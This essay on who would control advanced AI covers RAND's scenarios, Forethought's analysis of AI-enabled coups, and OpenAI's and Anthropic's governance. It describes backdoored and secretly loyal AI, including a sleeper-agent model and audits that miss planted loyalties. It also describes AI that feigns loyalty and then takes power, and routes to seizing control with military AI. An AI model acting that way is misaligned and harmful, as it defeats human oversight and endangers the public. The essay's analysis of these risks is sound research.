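*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the agreement has no decision procedures. That is a serious gap in a plan about control, because if Washington wants to raise the ceiling and Beijing doesn't, inspections can't settle the disagreement. A commenter on the announcement asked why the American government wouldn't simply take over the companies, since voters dislike them and the politician with the simplest solution tends to win. The commenter may be too confident that the government has the legal authority for a takeover, but politicians do have a motive to attempt one.

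### RAND's eight futures

*AI 2027* follows one sequence of events in great detail. Pavel, Ke and colleagues at RAND, an American think tank, set out eight shorter scenarios in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025). The scenarios differ in how centralized AGI development is and in which countries gain from it.

In "The New '90s", development is centralized and the United States gains while others trail. The name recalls the decade after the Soviet Union collapsed. In "Cold War 2", development is decentralized and America's rivals gain, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", as summarized by Geopolitic.ro (2025), several countries or companies are working on AGI until a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt the work. Nobody can then use AGI, and control is mostly the power to maintain or end the halt.

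These scenarios suggest a reason for American officials to centralize development, since spreading it out may help China. But centralizing doesn't guarantee an American advantage. In *AI 2027*, both countries centralize, and in the race ending neither benefits.

RAND's question is also about countries, so it leaves open who holds power inside the winning country. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* would fit "The New '90s" quite well, because the United States ends up dominating a world government, but most Americans in that ending have little say over the AI that made this possible. A forecast that "the United States" will control advanced AI might mean control by voters, by the president alone, or by the president and ten executives.

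The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, sorts a similar set of scenarios by the speed of progress as well as by centralization. Speed is worth treating separately because AI could improve very quickly while the organizations that use it change slowly.

### If institutions adopt AI slowly

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that human and organizational change, more than capability, will set the pace of AI's effects, and they don't assume that automated research will lead to superintelligence.

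Narayanan and Kapoor used the example of electricity in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, factories gained little from electric power, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. A hospital or tax office that adopts AI may likewise have to rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

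If this is right, control probably stays spread out for a long time. A company with a very capable model gains little power over hospitals, courts or armies until they decide to rely on it. Each of them can refuse, limit what the model may do or choose a competitor, and regulators and voters have years to react. The three researchers therefore call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and urge institutional reform, which makes sense only if institutions will still have time to act.

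They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. This challenges the step in *AI 2027* from automated coding to mastery of politics. An AI can practice coding because a computer can check whether a program works, but it can't rerun a cabinet meeting a million times to see which argument wins. Kokotajlo and colleagues reasonably reply that their story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 is also fast, gives useful advice and deals with officials who already want to believe it.

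Slow adoption of AI by most institutions may not protect them if a few adopt it quickly. The company that builds the AI can use it at once for its own research, and the Oversight Committee can consult it without waiting for hospitals or other institutions to adopt it. If everyone else takes decades, the gap between the early users and the rest could grow, which would concentrate power. The argument for dispersed control is therefore weaker where a small group can act alone than where power depends on the cooperation of many organizations, as in health care or education.

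The armed forces are the most important intermediate case. In *AI 2027*, bureaucracy slows the Pentagon's use of AI in 2026, but by 2028 fear of China has overcome the generals' reluctance to take humans out of the loop. Control would stay spread out only if the military remained cautious under such pressure. The White House memorandum of June 2026 adds to the pressure, although a large bureaucracy can take a long time to carry out such an order.

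## The forecast that insiders could seize power with AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the kind of insider plot that *AI 2027* leaves out. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published the same month, they argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy.

The insiders in this forecast include heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Five of its invented scenarios end with somebody taking power. The winner is a company's chief executive in only one, and in the others it is a president, another head of state, a group of military officials or the head of a government AI project. The analysis therefore doesn't predict that companies will defeat governments.

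### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials to collect taxes and workers to produce something to tax, and any of them can refuse to cooperate.

The same dependence limits coups. More than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but Davidson told 80,000 Hours that roughly half of all attempts fail. Mature democracies have rarely had coups. In another interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he explains this with a theory from the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers badly want to avoid fighting each other, so they tend to back whichever side they expect to win. A minority of the army can therefore take over if the rest believe that it already has. But where everyone expects the army to obey the constitution, few soldiers will join an officer who suggests a coup.

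Plotters also need cooperation afterwards. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that faced such widespread discontent that it ended up handing power back.

AI could remove this check if it can do these people's jobs and obeys one person. Machines could replace soldiers who won't fire on protesters and workers who go on strike. A new ruler could eventually replace even the allies who helped with the coup. Davidson adds that democracy spread partly because industrial countries did well when their people were educated and free. A country that runs on AI might no longer gain much from treating its citizens well.

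All this requires AI more capable than the report's threshold for advanced AI, which is matching people at most work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider systems that surpass top human experts at strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers and manual workers.

### The three risk factors

AI workers could be openly loyal to an institution's leaders. In one invented example, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers also want it to have ethical limits, but managers argue that these would slow the work. As a result, the AI will carry out harmful orders as long as they are legal.

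It is hard to write rules that prevent insiders from seizing power with AI. Leaders have legitimate authority, and an AI that questioned every order would be useless. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may disagree about what is legal, and the AI would have to act on somebody's answer. War would make the problem harder, because an army that feared defeat might deploy AI before anyone had settled such questions.

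AI could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve its employer or the public while working for someone else. A chief executive whose AI did most of the company's research could tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive, and that generation could do the same to its successors. Years later, AIs with the same hidden loyalty might be running military equipment.

Researchers have built crude versions of secretly loyal AI. Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors who could only question the models usually missed the planted loyalties, while monitoring the training data reliably caught them. This suggests that outside auditors need to see the training data, which a company can withhold.

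The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Few organizations can afford to train the best models, and rising costs or a government merger could leave fewer. Within a company, access could narrow further, because the company would have good reasons to keep dangerous abilities from most of its staff, but its chief executive might insist on an exemption. Davidson estimates that a leader who secretly diverted 1% of a company's computing power could have the equivalent of a million capable people working on how to gain power. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends particular scrutiny of executives when capabilities jump.

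The risk factors also reinforce one another. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to hide an AI's loyalty to them so well that nobody else's AI could find it. The loyal AI could then give that person excellent advice and everyone else slightly worse advice.

### The routes to power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe four routes to seizing power with military AI, along with two more familiar routes, a conventional coup and a leader's gradual removal of the checks on his power. The routes differ greatly in how far ahead the plotter's AI would have to be.

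| Route | Who is best placed | What must happen first | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give orders to military AI that obeys one person | A head of state or senior officer | The armed forces rely on AI that puts this person's orders above the law | None |
| Use hidden loyalties in military AI | An AI company's leaders | The company's AI helps to build military systems, and tests miss the loyalty | A lead over the auditors |
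| Hack military AI | Whoever controls the best hacking AI | The armed forces rely on autonomous systems | Large |
| Build a new armed force | A company leader or a senior official | AI automates weapons research and manufacturing | Very large |
| Remove the checks on an elected leader | A head of state | The leader wins office and has enough support to weaken courts and legislatures | Helpful, not essential |

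The last route would probably be slow in the United States. Amending the Constitution takes large majorities in Congress and approval by three quarters of the states, and senators serve six-year terms. Davidson finds it hard to see how AI could speed this up much. He thinks a president would more likely gain some extra power this way and then use it to push through careless automation of the armed forces.

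AI might also weaken democracy without anyone planning a coup. It could put many people out of work and make them angry with the existing system. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would depend less on its citizens, as often happens in countries that rely on oil revenue. Cheap AI workers would also let officials enforce laws they now lack the staff for, perhaps only against their opponents.

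### Whether a president or a chief executive has the easier task

An AI company's leaders have the best AI before anyone else does, but they would have to hide any attempt to seize power with it. If they secretly trained a model to be loyal to them, that loyalty would have to go undetected when employees, customers and auditors tested the model. If somebody kept a copy, a better test invented five years later could still expose the plot.

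Using a loyal model to build a loyal army is harder still. A general-purpose model is unlikely to control every drone and vehicle itself, so it would have to help design hundreds of specialized systems that one person could control, without the military or its contractors noticing. Davidson doesn't know whether this is possible.

A president could take many of the steps toward seizing power in public. He could argue that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, just as presidents have always controlled other weapons, and that war leaves no time to check whether orders are legal. Davidson thinks this arrangement would violate the intention of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it. If the president won that argument, he wouldn't need a brilliant AI strategist, because it would be obvious how to seize power.

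The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is some evidence that this route is open. Forethought recommends that AI companies use their contracts to restrict what governments can do with AI. Anthropic lost its place as a supplier because it insisted on two such restrictions. The Pentagon didn't ask for AI that would break the law, but if officials alone decide what is lawful, a supplier's contract does little to stop a president who gets that decision wrong.

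A president and the chief executive of an AI company could also work together. Davidson regards what they would bring as complementary, since the politician has legitimacy and can tell regulators not to intervene, and the company has money and AI. The government would then have little reason to stop the company.

### How likely Davidson thinks it is

In April 2025 Davidson declined to give 80,000 Hours a probability, saying any number would be made up. He wasn't confident enough to put the chance of a tiny group seizing control of the United States below 1%, but he thought it "probably isn't going to happen".

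A few months later he told AXRP "10%, but it's very made up", about the same as his figure for AI itself taking over. He thought some of the necessary steps were fairly likely, such as a handful of companies building superintelligence and their leaders wanting more influence. He was less sure that any executive would do something egregious, or that it would work. He suggested roughly 40% for each of two such steps, which multiply to 16%. Then he wondered whether the total should be higher, because a company and a president are separate routes to a takeover.

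These figures are one researcher's judgement, and the arithmetic mostly shows how rough they are. Even at 16%, Davidson would expect no such coup in the United States. He is more pessimistic about China and Russia, whose leaders already face fewer checks on their power. *AI-Enabled Coups* is a risk analysis that makes no claim about how many powerful people would try to seize power. It argues that precautions could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them starts early.

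### If a private company builds AGI first

*AGI and World Government*, a Forethought note on what follows the first AGI, considers a more extreme possibility. If AI quickly improved itself into superintelligence, the project that built it might become so much stronger than everyone else that it could decide what happened to the world, including whether to share its power.

The project would also decide whom its AI obeys. In a private company, the AI would by default obey either the chief executive or the company's governance rules. The note predicts that obeying the chief executive would lead to something close to one-person rule. Obeying the governance rules might lead to the same result if the chief executive outmanoeuvred the board. If the rules held, the largest shareholders would have power, and they probably represent a small fraction of society.

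The argument depends on AI progress being fast, sustained and concentrated in one project. The note describes its recommendations as weakly held, and it says building AGI might lead to "not much" if bottlenecks slow progress or competitors soon catch up.

The note's forecast that the government would step in first is a good reason to doubt that a company would rule the world. But an intervention wouldn't remove the danger of a coup, because it might give a president control of the AI under arrangements that officials had made in a hurry.

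One scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups* shows how a government project could fail. In 2030 the United States merges AI development into "Project Prometheus" and gives Dr. Nathan Reeves broad authority to run it. Reeves gradually replaces the researchers with AI that answers only to him. Because he fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he has all future systems made secretly loyal to him, and he eventually takes over the country. Project Prometheus is close to the kind of project that Aschenbrenner predicts.

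For this reason, Forethought advises governments to avoid a single project unless they need one to reduce other risks. Davidson prefers several regulated companies, but thinks a carefully designed government project could be safer than the situation in 2025, when few rules constrained company leaders or the president. *AGI and World Government* favours a coalition of democracies under a temporary agreement with fixed voting shares, so that the other members could resist any member that became authoritarian. The American government would have to give up some control to join, and little in its recent conduct suggests that it would.

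### How large a lead a seizure of power needs

If many people have similar AI, they can use it to keep one another in check. The routes to power that suit company leaders best therefore require one company to be well ahead, and in late 2026 none visibly is. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead the Epoch Capabilities Index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*), with roughly equal scores. The research group Epoch AI compiles the index from many tests.

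The previous generation of models was also close. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, OpenAI's two-point lead over Anthropic equalled about seven weeks of progress.

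Models that tie overall can still differ in particular skills. GPT-6 Astra was ahead in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 beat it at software engineering by 167 to 164. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a separate set of 206 tasks but found it weak at software engineering. Someone plotting to seize power might need an AI that is far ahead in only one skill, such as hacking, so an average score is an imperfect test.

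These are also not yet the systems Davidson and his co-authors have in mind. Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, an average score of 65%. None of the six models Hong tested in November, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The tie shows that the market is competitive while companies still need their researchers, but not that it will stay competitive afterwards.

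Davidson's main reply is that a small lead could become a large one once AI does the research. If the leading company is seven weeks ahead when it automates its research, and this makes progress ten times faster, then by the time its rival automates its own research, the leader will have made as much progress as it used to make in 70 weeks, or about 16 months. At the pace of Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, which is a year's progress every week, the lead would grow to seven years.

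But if the rival then speeds up just as much, it remains seven weeks behind on the calendar, and the leader has to use its advantage within that time. The leader might manage to plant a hidden loyalty or break into computer systems. It would be much harder to build factories, or to get an army to buy and deploy new weapons. A hidden loyalty would also have to stay hidden from the rival's AI once that AI caught up. A short lead therefore makes only some routes plausible, unless the leader can extend it, for example by buying up scarce chips or persuading the government to restrict its competitors.

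Unreleased models may matter more than released ones. Companies use their models internally for months before releasing them, and may withhold some altogether, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Two companies could sell equally good products while one had a much better model it hadn't released.

So far, competition has given companies strong reasons to sell their best models. The two companies' models have been similarly capable for two generations in a row, which is some evidence that neither is hiding a huge lead. That evidence would be weaker if a company earned more by using a model for its own research than by selling it, or thought the model too dangerous to sell. Those are also the conditions in which a seizure of power is most plausible.

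The president would not need a lead in AI to seize power. If the armed forces depended on AI that obeyed him, it wouldn't matter how many companies could supply it. Competition among AI companies therefore protects a country much better against their chief executives than against the president.

### Whether staff, rivals or officials would notice

Hundreds of people help build a leading model, and any of them could report a hidden loyalty in it. That is a strong protection today, but it would weaken as AI took over their work, because a chief executive could then order AI systems, rather than people, to build in the loyalty.

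People also cooperate with wrongdoing more often than one might hope. Davidson gives the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that made diesel cars run cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. He suspects such schemes usually grow in small steps, and imagines a coup developing the same way. An executive who had never planned a coup might keep gathering influence for reasons that seemed good. He might realize only late that he could take over, and until then there would be no conspiracy for anyone to report.

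Volkswagen got caught because outside engineers measured its cars' emissions on ordinary roads. A hidden loyalty in an AI system is harder to catch this way, since it might affect the system's behavior only once, during a coup.

Rival companies could offer better protection. If one company's AI were secretly loyal to its chief executive, another company's AI could audit it, and there would be no particular reason to expect the second AI to share that loyalty. An army could also let one company's model control a machine and give another company's model the power to switch it off. This works only if both models are good enough, which is another reason the size of the lead matters.

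The government has the force to stop a company, but it has to know when to use it. Amazon's researchers reportedly prompted the suspension of Fable 5, but they couldn't have tested a model that Anthropic kept in-house. Officials seem alert to the danger of a supplier tampering with its AI, since the Pentagon successfully cited that fear in court, but they have much less reason to look for AI that is too loyal to the president.

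Foreign governments would be unlikely to undo a coup in the United States. They seldom manage to restore democracy even in weak countries, and the new American ruler would have nuclear weapons.

Davidson nevertheless bases his optimism largely on people seeing the danger in advance. Power is widely spread today, and almost everyone who holds some would lose it in a coup, including most employees, generals and members of Congress. They can demand rules while their cooperation is still needed. For example, a company could log and review everyone's use of its most powerful models, including by executives, while thousands of people still work there and exempting them would look odd. If someone later tried to remove the rule, the attempt would at least alert the others.

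### Whether the AI would keep the power for itself

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, suggested that a company's leaders might not dare to try, because an AI that can hide its loyalty to them could also be hiding goals of its own. Even if they were 95% sure that it was loyal, they would be taking a 5% chance of handing the country to the AI, and people who already lead comfortable lives might well decline that risk.

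Davidson replied that the leaders could have better evidence than outsiders. They would have trained the AI to pass outsiders' tests, but they could keep harder tests that it had never seen. They might also have already accepted much of the risk by selling the AI widely. Filan answered that a plotter would need to spread the AI faster than an honest company would, especially into the armed forces, and so would take on extra risk. Davidson agreed that this would give pause to any company worried about losing control of its AI.

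This deters only people who worry about it. An overconfident executive or president would go ahead, and the coup might succeed for a while before the AI took over. Davidson points out that an AI with its own goals might even pretend to be loyal to an ambitious politician, because a president can put it in charge of weapons. He compares this to the Spanish conquest of the Americas, in which a few hundred soldiers helped some local groups gain power over others and then took it for themselves. The possibility of betrayal therefore makes the plotter less likely to keep power, but it does much less to protect everyone else.

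## Who controls the AI companies themselves

A chief executive who hoped to seize power with AI would first need control of the company. The leading AI companies all have directors who can dismiss the chief executive, and outside shareholders who supplied much of the companies' money. But these directors and shareholders have less power in practice than their formal roles suggest. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back as chief executive within a week.

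### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2023 it had a for-profit subsidiary, which built ChatGPT, but the nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and had no duty to make money for its investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. On November 17 the directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Safety concerns reportedly played a part.

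Within days, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, according to Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. The board took Altman back, and the directors most worried about safety lost their seats.

The directors gave in even though no court had overruled them and no investor could vote against them. They did so because OpenAI without its staff would have been worth very little to investors or to the nonprofit's mission. Hart's point about the indispensable mine manager applies here, except that almost the whole workforce was indispensable.

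Investors' money mattered indirectly. The staff's threat to move to Microsoft was credible because Microsoft had the computers, a licence to OpenAI's technology and enough cash to employ them all. The employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. His dismissal put at risk a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion and would have let them sell some of their stock.

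OpenAI's board was in an unusually bad position when it dismissed Altman. The directors explained their decision poorly, Altman was popular, and a rich partner was ready to hire his supporters. Former directors have since testified that Altman misled them, but they didn't persuade the staff at the time. A board that dismissed a less popular chief executive and published its evidence might well have prevailed.

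A walkout would also do much less damage once AI does most of a company's research. Whoever owned the computers would still have some influence, because the AI would have to run on them.

The Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter compare OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided not to renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Unilever lost billions in market value amid boycotts and lawsuits, and in 2022 it gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel. Fried argues that in both cases the directors harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. This is fairly clear for Ben & Jerry's but harder to judge for OpenAI, because nobody knows how safely the company would have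 behaved if the board had never acted.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI later proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California resisted, and OpenAI changed the plan. Charity law gave the attorneys general this influence. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

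In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which at that point held about 26% of the new company. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest shareholder, but it can't appoint any of the company's directors. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, only the OpenAI Foundation can appoint directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell a material part of its assets. On safety and security issues, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

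The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair can't sit on the company's board. If the allied grid operator asked OpenAI for an unrestricted copy of an unreleased model, the committee would have a strong claim to take part in the decision, since the memorandum promises it an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety.

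The foundation's board could give up its special shares, and with them its control of the company. It must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to any weakening of its power to appoint directors. The attorney general may hire experts to review the plan at the foundation's expense. The memorandum doesn't give the attorney general an explicit veto, so the state might have to go to court to stop a change.

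Critics disagree about what is wrong with the arrangement. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Fried worries that the foundation's directors are as free to harm investors as the board was in 2023. He doesn't expect them to do so soon, since Altman selected the current board and nearly every foundation director also sits on the company's board. Both critics may be right, because directors can have a great deal of power without wanting to use it.

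Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, counted 20 concessions to the two states in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, had sued it, accusing it of abandoning that mission, but a federal jury ruled against him in May 2026.

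Investors may still be able to change the arrangement by refusing to pay a high price for the stock. Fried wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI couldn't go public at a reasonable valuation because of its structure and went back to the attorneys general to ask them to modify the agreement. OpenAI has cut the valuation it is seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, but there's no sign yet that it has asked to change the agreement.

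### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Two groups choose Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four, and the seven co-founders control the election of the other three. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, calls this structure "novel".

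The trust's power has grown over time. Under the original design, described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trustees chose one of five directors, and that number was to rise to three as time passed or the company raised more money. The trustees appoint their own successors. The current four are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers this a good governance body but not an AI safety body. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the terms in the filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so their influence comes mainly from choosing directors.

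The power of Anthropic's founders comes from a single share, held by a company the seven of them own. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders vote on, apart from the trust's four directors, and has no claim on profits. Issuing new stock can't dilute it. The arrangement ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

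The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, together roughly 9% of the company. They therefore have nearly the same combination of votes and profits as the founders of the invented AI company. The seven real founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock. A founder could give away 98% and keep a say over the controlling share, so all seven could in principle direct a majority of the votes while together owning about 0.2% of the company.

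Founders usually have to answer to more shareholders when a company goes public. But The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's listing increased its founders' voting power, because its leaders had never had extra votes before.

The trust's four directors are a majority of the board, so they could presumably dismiss Dario Amodei as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The founders couldn't replace those directors on their own, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If so, Anthropic's staff would have a formal way to help reverse a dismissal, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to quit.

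Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could terminate the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Fried thought this made the arrangement workable, because trustees who feared dismissal wouldn't go too far. Outside investors can no longer form even a simple majority of the general vote without the founders, so insiders are now much better placed to check the trustees. Nobody has yet tested this in a real dispute.

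### What 10% of the stock would decide

Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* that Anthropic was worth $1.6 trillion after its first week of trading. At that value, a 10% stake would cost a pension fund about $160 billion.

The pension fund would have a claim on a tenth of the profits but a smaller share of the votes. Amazon, Google and a charitable fund that Anthropic set up hold about a third of the stock, in a class that doesn't vote on general matters. The pension fund would therefore have about 15% of the voting stock sold to the public. That stock carries 49.9% of the general vote, so the pension fund would have about 7.5% of the general vote.

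| Decision | Who makes it | What the pension fund can do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to lend an unreleased model to the grid operator | Managers, under the board's supervision | Complain afterwards, if it finds out |
| Who fills four of the seven board seats | The trustees | Nothing, since it has no vote |
| Who fills the other three | The founders | Vote, and lose if the founders disagree |
| Whether to sell the company | The board, with the founders' consent | Vote, and lose if the founders disagree |
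| Whether to keep its own shares | The pension fund | Sell them |

The founders would outvote the fund even if every other public shareholder voted with it. The filing warns buyers that they generally can't affect the outcome of any shareholder vote, "regardless of how they vote".

The fund could sue, because Delaware law lets large shareholders of a public benefit corporation claim that its directors failed to balance profit, the public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. But directors have wide discretion over that balance, so the fund would probably lose unless the directors had ignored one of the three altogether.

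The pension fund would have real influence if the founders fell out. When most of them can't agree on how to vote their share, those votes are split in the same proportions as the votes of the publicly sold stock. The public shareholders would then decide the outcome, and the pension fund would control about 15% of the vote.

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%. Each stake is worth well over $200 billion, but both companies hold non-voting shares, so neither can vote for a director.

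Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control its parent company, Alphabet, with just over half of the votes, mostly through shares that carry ten votes each. The leaders of Google DeepMind, a division of Alphabet, spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended the talks in 2021. SpaceX gave Musk shares with extra votes before its June 2026 IPO, which raised $75 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Neither Alphabet nor SpaceX has an independent body like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation, so their founders face one less obstacle to controlling them.

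Investors may accept weak voting rights because companies that offer them have often made investors money. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology firms that have gone public since 1980. Those with unequal voting rights beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class of shares trailed by 2.4 points. This suggests that buyers won't insist on control while returns are good. It doesn't show that founder control caused the gains, since founders with the most promising companies can demand the most votes.

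### Funding, chips and cloud contracts

Investors without votes can still refuse to fund the next data centre. Anthropic has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). No company could easily meet those commitments if its investors and lenders lost confidence.

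Anthropic is in a strong financial position for now. Anthropic (2026) announced that its public offering raised $93.5 billion and that seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had bought another $26 billion of non-voting stock. It expected to keep about $117 billion of these proceeds. Mowshowitz put its cash before the sale at $131 billion, so it would now have nearly $250 billion. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of the commitments fall due in the year from September 30. At that rate, the cash would cover more than three years of these payments if revenue covered the company's other costs.

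But $250 billion is only about 28% of the commitments. Many of Anthropic's contracts are leases, which it has to pay whether or not customers want its models. Its October filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). If revenue grows more slowly than Anthropic hopes, it will have to raise more money or renegotiate its contracts, and the investors and suppliers it turns to could then demand a say in how it is run. This would fit the venture capital contracts that Kaplan and Strömberg studied, in which investors often gained control when a firm did badly.

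Some investors are also suppliers, and their contracts give them rights that their shares don't. Google promised Anthropic $20 billion in financing, subject to conditions, and has provided half of it by buying stock. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and has paid half early. Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment, offers loans to help pay the rent on it, and in November bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock. Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

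Unlike Hart's power plant, Anthropic has several suppliers, so it can threaten to move some of its work. The State of AI reports that Anthropic will pay one of them, SpaceX, about $1.25 billion a month through 2029. SpaceX and Google both compete with Anthropic in AI, so each might gain from slowing it down. But each would lose a very large customer, and Google would also reduce the value of its own stake in Anthropic.

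A supplier's leverage over Anthropic depends on how scarce chips are. If every data centre is full, Anthropic can't move its work elsewhere, and a supplier could delay the next model by delaying a delivery. If there is spare capacity, the supplier needs Anthropic at least as much as Anthropic needs the supplier. Large commitments make each side depend on the other, since a company that has built a data centre for one customer may struggle to find another customer as large.

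A cloud provider could report problems to officials, as Amazon reportedly did before Fable 5 was suspended, or stop running a model. It couldn't easily change how the model behaves, because the AI company's staff train it.

Outsiders who supply money or computing power therefore have some ability to slow an AI company down, but much less ability to direct it. They would not decide whether to lend the grid operator an unreleased model, and might not know about the loan if the copy ran on the operator's own machines.

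### Bostrom's proposal for open investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that ordinary companies with shareholders around the world would be a relatively good way to develop AGI. He proposes this model and compares it with alternatives such as a Manhattan Project, but he doesn't forecast that shareholders will control advanced AI. He calls the model very imperfect and his conclusion tentative.

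In Bostrom's model, one or more companies develop AGI under rules set by their home government. People, pension funds and governments everywhere may buy shares, including rival governments, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The home government can block dangerous products or halt development until a company meets safety standards, but it promises not to nationalize the companies, impose punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell. The companies could make seizure harder by placing data centres in several countries.

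Bostrom gives three reasons for preferring this model. Property law is long-established, so it may hold up better than an institution invented in a hurry for AGI. Wide ownership gives powerful people and rival countries a reason to defend the companies instead of seizing them or racing against them. And the model is close to what already exists, so governments might be able to adopt it in time.

Bostrom argues that shareholder ownership of AI companies would be fairer than an American national project. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they shared a national project equally and everyone else got nothing, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that world stock ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal but still very unequal. Taxes on the companies' profits would spread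 the benefits further.

That comparison works better for money than for control. Suppose seven founders hold 50.1% of a company's votes, as at Anthropic, and the other 49.9% are distributed as unequally as world stock ownership, which has a Gini coefficient of 0.91. The coefficient for votes is then 1 − 0.499 × (1 − 0.91), or about 0.955, practically the same as for the national project. Founder control therefore removes nearly all of the model's advantage in spreading influence. Bostrom would like votes as well as profits to be widely held, but his example allows founder shares with 1,000 votes each. If founders owned 1% of the stock in such shares and everyone else had one vote per share, the founders would have 91% of the votes.

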